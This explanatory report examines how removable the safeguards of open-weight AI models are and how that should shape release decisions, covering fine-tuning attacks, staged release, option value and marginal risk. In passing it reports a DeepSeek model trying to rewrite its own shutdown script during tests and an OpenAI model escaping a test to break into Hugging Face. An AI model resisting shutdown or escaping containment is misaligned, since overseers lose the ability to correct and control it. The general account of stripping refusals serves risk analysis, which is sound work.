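# Tamper resistance in decisions to release open-weight AI models

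## What is decided when a model's weights are released

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its developer may have added safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anyone who has the parameters can change these safeguards too. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands before it fails. Every developer that releases a capable model takes a position, stated or not, on how much tamper resistance matters.

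### Weights, hosting and downloading

A large language model such as GPT or Claude is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can predict text, and the weights store much of what it has learned, as Scientific American explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

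Most people who use AI never download a model's weights. They use a website, an app, or software that sends requests through an API, a channel by which one program calls another. The model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can read or block requests, change the model overnight, or close the user's account. People who download the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, and they can use or alter it without anyone's permission. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device. A model the size of Kimi K3 does not, and many of its users will reach it through other companies that host it, which choose their own filters or run none.

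The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a range of release options from least to most open. A company can keep a model entirely private, host it for users, host it and allow some retraining, make the weights downloadable, or publish the weights with data and code.

That last step is roughly the difference between "open-weight" and "open-source", terms that news reports often use interchangeably. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run the trained weights, and open-source if the training data and code come with them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is open-source. People still disagree about how much a developer must disclose to call a model open-source. The distinction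 matters less for safeguards, because the weights alone are enough to change a model. Data and code matter more to an outsider who wants to check a developer's account of what it left out of training.

Weights also come with a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, while Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of the custom terms. A licence also does not change the model itself, so someone planning a crime can ignore the terms.

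### Safeguards that stay with the host and safeguards that travel

A company that hosts its own model can protect it with service-layer guardrails, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic, which makes Claude, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Downloaded weights don't include these guardrails. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it off.

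A provider's filters can make a large difference to a model's behaviour, and people who download the weights run the model without them. In late November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during tests. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

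Built-in safeguards sit in the weights themselves and so travel with them. Three kinds come up again and again in release decisions.

In refusal training, the developer trains a model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests, though its weights may still contain the information needed to answer them.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text before training, so that the model never learns it and can provide little of it even when it complies with a request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added after training.

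In tamper-resistant training, the developer prepares a model so that later attempts to retrain it for harmful behaviour go slowly or fail. Open-weight developers need this protection, but the methods have performed poorly so far. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute judged that a person could easily undo the methods then available in minutes, using a few dozen training examples.

### Why fine-tuning undoes refusals cheaply

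Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and is one of the main reasons people want open weights. A hospital can adapt a model to medical notes, and a small team can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect.

A small amount of further training can reverse refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model picks up most of its core knowledge during the first and by far the longest phase of training, on trillions of fragments of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later, is comparatively light, and changes when the model will use what it knows. If further training reverses that change, the knowledge is still there to use. Researchers have found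 that refusals can weaken even without ill intent, when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless material.

By 2026 this was common practice as well as a laboratory result. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removal burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is somewhat more tentative. It treats the real-world effectiveness of tamper-resistance techniques as an open question, partly because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how robust a safeguard is.

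### Resistance to whom?

If every built-in safeguard fails eventually, calling one "tamper-resistant" means little without saying who the attacker is and what resources they would need to remove it. Makers of safes rate them by how many minutes they hold out against a given set of tools. For AI models, the equivalent is the attack budget, which is the computing power, data, skill and time that a test allows the person trying to remove the safeguard.

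An attacker might be a hobbyist with one gaming computer, a few free weekends and whatever data is available online, or a well-funded criminal or state group with rented data-centre machines, several specialists and half a year. Refusal training may stop neither. A model whose training data was well filtered could plausibly stop the hobbyist, who would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, yet fail to stop the group, which can do both. A test that allows only the hobbyist's budget doesn't show whether the model would withstand the group.

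The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as somewhat reassuring that many users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. This is correct but incomplete, because once a skilled person removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, anyone can download it. Hosting sites can take the altered copy down, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. If a safeguard is meant to keep a danger out of general circulation, it should therefore be judged against the resources of the most capable person willing to share the altered model.

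### Three ways to count a safeguard

Heron is a hypothetical model that, as shipped, refuses to help anyone break into a computer network. Without the refusals, it can do the work of a competent junior hacker. The developer's testers needed two weeks and $20,000 to remove them.

The developer can assume that somebody will remove the safeguard, and evaluate the model without it. The two weeks and the $20,000 then no longer affect the decision. The developer has to decide whether it is acceptable to give anyone who wants it a model that can do a junior intruder's work. It may be acceptable if models already available do that work about as well, because the release then adds little risk. If it is not, the developer keeps the weights private, however good the model's refusals are. For a model protected by data filtering, the same approach means trying to teach the model the missing material and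 evaluating the result.

The developer can instead treat the refusals as partial protection. If removing them takes two weeks and $20,000, that will deter a bored teenager but not a ransomware gang. The developer therefore assumes fewer attackers, or a short head start for the people who defend networks, and releases the weights if the remaining danger looks tolerable. This requires an honest estimate of how much protection the refusals provide, and that estimate has to drop sharply once someone posts a copy with the refusals removed.

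The developer can instead rely on the refusals. It accepts that Heron would be too dangerous to publish without them, but publishes it because it believes they will hold. The safety case for release then depends on the refusals, and so on how well they were tested.

These approaches lead to different decisions if, the day before release, a stranger strips Heron's refusals in an afternoon for $50. A developer that assumed the refusals would be removed goes ahead as planned. One that gave them partial credit has to redo its estimate and may change its mind. One that relied on them has lost its whole case for release and should stop. If the stranger did this a day after release, it would be too late for any of them to stop.

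Developers can take different approaches to different risks. A company might assume that safeguards against hacking will be removed, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and rely on data filtering for biological weapons. Developers don't always say which approach they are taking. OpenAI came close to assuming removal with gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reported that versions it had adversarially fine-tuned did not reach its threshold for high capability.

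### Who publishes strong models, and why the question became urgent

Meta made open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 most of the capable ones were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, but offer their strongest systems only through hosted services. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July. That same month, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of AI systems.

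Tamper resistance is pressing because open models are now only a short way behind closed ones in skills that can do harm. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. During 2025 several developers had already added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For hosted models, much of that protection consists of filters and account enforcement. An open-weight model that reaches the same level a few months later is released without them, so its protection depends on the safeguards built into its weights.

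According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time in August because of cybersecurity risk, and then published them. In late September, Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. That conclusion may be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells closed models.

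An incident from the same summer supports the other side. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site where people share AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Such refusals would have slowed an attacker, but here they slowed the victim's investigation, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

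Chinese developers have begun to put their positions in writing. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Every model it plans to release must be tested for cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, manipulation and loss of control, without service-layer guardrails. The document was gone from the company's website by the next day, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Testing without the host's filters is progress, but less than assuming that downloaders will remove the model's own safeguards, because a model can pass such a test thanks to refusal training that a downloader can then strip out. Guancha's account doesn't mention any tests with the refusals removed.

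Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to lower the risk of releasing the weights. Whether this counts as partial credit or reliance depends on what the companies would do if fine-tuning restored the abilities.

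## Why a release cannot be undone, and what that demands of safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies people download. Each copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer. People upload copies to mirror sites. They also fine-tune, compress or merge the model and publish the results under new names, and these derivatives keep most of the original's knowledge. If the developer deletes its own download page, people can still get the model or its derivatives from many other sources.

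In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Researchers are working on tools that trace a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help hosting sites find renamed copies, but these tools can't find copies on private disks.

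Licences do little to prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

Patching has the same problem as deletion. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old version. Companies that built products on the old weights also keep the flaw until they switch.

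A developer can roll back a hosted model because everyone uses the copy on the developer's servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had no way to roll back and people were downloading more than three million times a month. A rollback limits how long a failure lasts, though it doesn't repair harm that has already happened.

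### A defence fixed on release day

The developer of an open-weight model chooses the model's built-in safeguards once, based on what it knows on release day, while attackers can wait for better methods and tools. A year later, somebody may publish a better way to remove safeguards, or the same computing power may cost half as much. A newer AI model may also do work that used to need a specialist, such as preparing the data for retraining.

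Nobody can test a safeguard against a method that doesn't exist yet, and even the existing methods are hard to cover. Casper and colleagues explain that trying every known attack would take too much computing power, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many ways. Safeguards that hold against some kinds of tampering have failed against others. Most research on tamper resistance is about fine-tuning, although researchers know of several other ways to change a model. Passing a test therefore means that the safeguard held against the methods the testers had tried by that date, with the effort they spent.

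David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that this limitation matters most for open-weight developers, who cannot correct a mistake after release.

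The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that stripping the guardrails from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise, but had become far more accessible and popular within a few months. A developer that had set its safeguards a year earlier, expecting only experts to attack them, would have misjudged who the attackers would be.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above what its developer advertised. Even if the developer assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, and tested the model without them at release, the same weights may be able to do more two years later.

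### How quickly protection can wear away

Two hypothetical examples show how much time matters. If each year there is a 30% chance that somebody breaks a safeguard and shares the result, the safeguard has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of surviving three years. If removing another safeguard costs $1 million on release day and the cost halves every year, removing it will cost about $31,000 after five years.

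| Years after release | Chance the first safeguard is unbroken | Cost of removing the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 70% | $500,000 |
| 2 | 49% | $250,000 |
| 3 | 34% | $125,000 |
| 4 | 24% | $62,500 |
| 5 | 17% | $31,250 |

A criminal group with $50,000 to spend could not remove the second safeguard on release day, but could during the fifth year. If the developer wants removal to still cost $1 million after five years, it needs a safeguard that costs $32 million to remove on release day.

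If a hosted model had the first safeguard, with the same 30% yearly risk, and the host needed two weeks to replace it after each break, the model would spend an average of about two weeks unprotected over three years. The open-weight model would spend an average of about fourteen months unprotected over the same period, and if its safeguard had broken, it would remain unprotected afterward.

Real risks won't follow such a smooth curve. Many people attack a popular model in its first days, so the risk may be highest then, and surviving those attacks is some evidence that a safeguard works. But one new method could defeat many safeguards at once. The starting price of $1 million is also high. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open how much the difficulty of finding suitable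 training data would add.

### The option value of waiting

Once a developer publishes its weights, it can't take them back. If it waits, it can still publish them later, and keeping that choice open is itself a reason to wait.

The argument comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for natural environments threatened by development. In the simplest version, someone must decide whether to build on a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being, without yet knowing what it will be worth in its natural state. Building is permanent. The usual method was to replace the unknown future values with their averages and pick the option with the larger total. This omits the value of being able to decide again later, knowing more, which is possible only if the land is preserved now.

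The same reasoning applies to model weights, again with invented numbers. A developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its safeguard will hold. Releasing the model does 60 units of good if the safeguard holds and 100 units of harm if it fails. Releasing today is therefore worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 units on average, so it looks worthwhile.

But suppose the developer can wait a year and learn whether the safeguard holds. The delay reduces the good from 60 units to 50, but the developer then publishes only if the safeguard holds. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 units on average, more than releasing today, even though that also has a positive value.

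This depends on learning something. If the developer knew no more at the end of the year than at the start, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5, and it should release at once. The option value is the difference between 35 and 5. In general it is

E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W]),

where R and W are the later payoffs from releasing and withholding, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference is never negative, and that postponing has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn in the meantime.

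Waiting can be worthwhile even if the extra year doesn't reveal every weak safeguard. In the example, waiting is worth 5 units plus 30 times the share of weak safeguards that testing exposes during the extra year, so it beats immediate release once that share passes about 23%. A developer that wants to justify a delay should therefore be able to say what it will test during that time and why the results might change its decision.

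Some harms may only become visible once people use a technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that society should generally adopt AI faster in such cases, because it then finds the problems sooner. His case is stronger when adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about misuse over time and conclude that it should adopt gradually. These positions conflict less than they seem to for open-weight models, because a developer can learn from real use by hosting the model, which it can reverse, before it irreversibly releases the weights.

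### What weakens the case for waiting

A safeguard's failure can still matter four years after release, even though models go out of date quickly. Customers mostly want the best model available, but attackers may only need one that is capable enough. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates concerns about the most advanced models from concerns about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. A model that can do that today will still be able to do it when better models exist, and it becomes harmless only if the grid is better defended by then. If other downloadable models offer the same help, the old one is still dangerous but adds little risk.

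Toner's distinction is also a reason not to wait very long. Once one developer achieves an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls steeply. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A single developer that withholds a model therefore delays the spread of an ability but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

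Withholding a model may delay access only briefly if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one. It can also delay defenders for longer than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities through a hosted service or use a foreign substitute, while a small organisation defending its own network often can't. This objection is serious where good substitutes exist or soon will, but much weaker for a model that is well ahead of everything else people can download. Every developer also has an incentive to believe that its rivals are closer than they are.

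Closed weights carry some risk too, because somebody can steal them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers. In the invented example, a 5% chance of a theft that does the full 100 units of harm lowers the value of waiting from 35 to about 28, which is still more than twice the value of releasing today. The risk of theft is a reason to improve security during the wait, and only a very high risk would be a reason not to wait.

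Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about global warming. Postponing action avoids spending that could not be recovered, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. Similarly, a hospital or network defender that goes without a useful model for a year may suffer losses that a later release won't repair. The loss from waiting, which the example set at 10, should include these. If it were above about 43 of the 60 units of good, the developer should release immediately, even though it would learn everything by waiting a year.

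### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last or not at all. This applies the option-value argument, since the developer tries to learn as much as it can while it can still stop the release.

The length of the stages varies widely across the five releases Commey compares. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published the weights eleven days later. Eleven days may be enough to notice obvious faults, but it is hardly enough to study misuse, fix the problems found and test the model again.

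A hosted stage shows the developer how people use the model, but it reveals little about tamper resistance because users can't access the weights. A fine-tuning service, in which customers send in training examples and the developer retrains the model on its own machines, reveals more. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using such a service as a step towards open release would usually not want to restrict the examples, since it wants to see what people would do with the weights. The developer can still shut the service down. But the service can miss some attacks, because it doesn't allow every change that somebody with the weights could make.

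The developer can also give the weights to a few trusted testers. These testers can try anything, but each of them then holds a copy that could leak.

Some technical schemes fall between hosting a model and publishing it. One keeps part of the model on the developer's server, so that no user has all of it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and that nobody yet understands well how this changes for large ones. The constant traffic between user and server also slows the model down. Another scheme publishes encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

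All of these stages offer protection only before publication. Staged release can't recover anything afterward, and it achieves little if the developer has fixed the publication date in advance and no finding would change it.

### Giving defenders time

Toner proposes using the delay to prepare society as well as to test the model. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new ability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines. Delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier can lengthen the buffer.

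Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They want society to reduce the harm that a given spread of an ability would cause, because controlling who has the ability becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Such defences still help after release, unlike anything the developer can do to its model. For example, a hospital with patched software is safer from every copy of a model, including copies with their safeguards removed.

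The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, which leaves little time to overhaul a power company's security. In Commey's example, defenders with early access need two years on average to put protection in place, while skilled attackers need three months to find a substitute model. A one-year head start then gives defenders only about an 11% chance of finishing first, and a longer one barely helps. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

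A tamper-resistant safeguard can lengthen the buffer, because it holds back people who can't yet remove it. It has to last until the relevant defences are ready. If DNA screening needs three more years, the hypothetical safeguard with a 30% yearly risk of failure has a 34% chance of lasting long enough. Raising that chance to 90% would require a yearly risk of about 3.5%. A test on release day can't establish such a low figure, because it covers only the methods known that day. The developer would need defences that will be ready sooner, or a model whose release would be tolerable even without the safeguard.

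## Judging the added risk of a model whose safeguards can be removed

A model can be dangerous without its safeguards and still add little danger, because people may already be able to download something just as capable. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Much of the argument about open weights is now about marginal risk. The US government's 2024 review of open-weight models used the idea, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it.

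### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of one kind of misuse at a time. The method is adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The examples below come from the paper's trial of the method on software that finds security flaws automatically.

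1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency might both search software for flaws, but by different means.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Companies layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws.
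4. Give evidence of what open models add, given the risk and the defences already there.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Defenders can run the same models on their own software and patch what they find.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Here one assumption is that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. Every study described its threat at least in part, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk and four didn't discuss their uncertainties. For example, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that can cause pandemics without checking whether a web search turns up the same information.

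Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but on its own it doesn't show that open models increase the risk. It also doesn't show that the risk is low. A developer that cites the lack of evidence as a reason to publish is assuming that the risk is low before taking a step it can't reverse. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which is relevant when considering where the burden of proof falls.

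Their own trials of the method produced two different results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, and knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at it with open models. That finding was reasonable in February 2024, but open models could do far more by the summer of 2026, so an analyst would have to repeat the steps.

They found considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. A perfect safeguard on the next image model would help little, because the models already in circulation lack one and will stay in use.

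### Which scores to compare

In its simplest form,

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline,

where the baseline is the set of models and tools that people have if the developer publishes nothing. Removable safeguards affect both terms. People who download the new model can strip out its refusals, so the analyst has to score it without them. But people can do the same to the open models that are already public, so those need a score without refusals too.

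Suppose a new model scores 5 out of 100 on a test of dangerous abilities with its refusals in place, and 48 once testers remove them. The best existing open model scores 4 with its refusals and 40 without. There are four ways to subtract one from the other:

| | Existing model with refusals (4) | Existing model without refusals (40) |
|---|---|---|
| New model with refusals (5) | 1 | −35 |
| New model without refusals (48) | 44 | 8 |

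The relevant added risk is 8, the difference between the two models' scores when both are stripped of their safeguards. A developer that scores its own model as shipped and the existing one stripped gets −35, and could claim that its release makes the world safer. A critic who scores the new model stripped and the existing one as shipped gets 44. Scoring both models as shipped treats them alike and gives 1, but that figure covers only people who leave the safeguards in place.

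The −35 couldn't be right in any case. Publishing a new model doesn't take the old one away, so an attacker will use whichever is better. If N is the score an attacker can get out of the new model and B is the best score already available, the attacker gains

max(N, B) − B.

With N at 48 and B at 40, the gain is 8. If nobody could remove the new model's refusals, N would be 5 and the gain would be zero. A release can still reduce risk overall by helping defenders, but the analyst has to show that separately, in the fifth step.

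The same formula gives the value of tamper resistance. In this example, a perfect safeguard would prevent 8 points of added ability. If the best existing open model scored only 10, the same safeguard would prevent 38. With a partial safeguard, if the strongest attacker the developer has in mind could only restore the new model's score to 43, the model would still add 3 points. Tamper resistance therefore matters most for a model well ahead of everything else that people can download, and much less for one that is behind other open models.

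A score measures risk only indirectly. An eight-point difference may have no practical effect, or it may separate a model that can suggest an attack from one that can complete it.

### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline should also include closed models, but count only the help an attacker can get from them despite their service-layer guardrails. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since its safeguards can also fail.

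Official tests often switch off a model's guardrails to measure its maximum ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this with American closed models when it and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, the most severe outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But most attackers can't use the closed models with their guardrails off. If those guardrails hold, an open model that is much less capable than the closed ones can still give attackers a lot they didn't have.

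The baseline also differs from one attacker to another. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a hobbyist could not run it at home. A new model that runs on a laptop could greatly increase what that person can do, even if it scores below Kimi K3.

It is harder to decide whether to count models that a rival is expected to publish soon. If two companies are each about to publish a model that scores 48, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other will publish anyway. Yet if both held back, the best open model would still score 40. An analyst should measure added risk against the models already public, and report any forecast about rivals separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on it.

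### When small additions pile up

Each release that passes a marginal-risk test becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 40, and five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 8 points higher than the previous best. A reviewer who accepts an increase of 8 points would approve all five. The best available score would double to 80 without anyone having decided whether a 40-point increase was acceptable. One company could cause the same increase by publishing five models in small steps.

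One reply is to compare every release with the models that were public on a fixed date. If that date is before the series began, the fifth release adds 40 points, an increase the reviewer can see. But withholding the fifth model would prevent only 8 of those points, because a model that scores 72 is already public. Using a fixed baseline therefore means blaming the last developer for increases that the others caused, and after a few years almost every new model will exceed the baseline by a wide margin.

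Another option is an absolute threshold. If no developer may publish a model that scores above 60, the third release fails at 64, whatever earlier releases scored. This works as long as every developer complies. Once one of them publishes a model that scores 64, holding the others to 60 protects very little. A rule could then let the others publish models that score up to 64, although this rewards whoever broke the threshold first.

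Developers could also record both how much a model adds to what was public the day before and the total added since the fixed date. The fifth developer would report 8 and 40. These records wouldn't determine any decision, but a government could act on them before the total reached 40. The tests would have to stay comparable for years, which is difficult because models improve so fast that the tests become too easy for them.

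The 8 measures what one developer would prevent by holding back its release, and the 40 measures what a policy of approving such releases has allowed. The objection is therefore strong against a government or industry standard that looks only at marginal risk, but weaker against a single developer that has no influence over the others.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their framework as a complete rule for releasing models. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks or counting what society loses if a developer withholds a model, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

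### How far open models trail in cyber skills

How much ability a new open model could add depends partly on how far open models are behind the closed frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests used for the estimate.

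The testers gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest require only a general technical background, and the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

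AISI also had the models autonomously attack simulated company networks. In one of these, the full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the frontier.

AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. They also lacked human defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run company. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals didn't persist. The two open models' scores are therefore close to what they would be without safeguards, which is what a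 marginal-risk comparison needs.

Price also matters, and comparing scores leaves it out. Many cheap attempts by a weaker model may be worth more than a few by a stronger one. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore afford 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro.

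A lag in months also doesn't measure the size of the gap in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open models AISI tested in July matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether later open models would make the same jumps.

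A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders had been under debate. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) argued that progress in open models had made the debate about such limits irrelevant. AISI's results suggest that his conclusion was premature, because in July nobody had yet shown that people could download anything like Mythos.

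### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

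Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so the company spent part of its delay on safeguards that would not apply to the open-weight release.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days, warning that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably make threats grow much faster. On 29 September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete, working attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards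 on. The paper concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

The bypass rates are the less important part of this evidence. They compare a downloadable model with hosted ones, and a skilled group that has the weights doesn't need to use prompts to get past a model's refusals. CAISI made this point about GLM-5.2, noting that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists hostile prompts. If GLM-5.3 had passed all of Anthropic's tests, it would have delayed casual users for longer but given skilled attackers about as much additional help.

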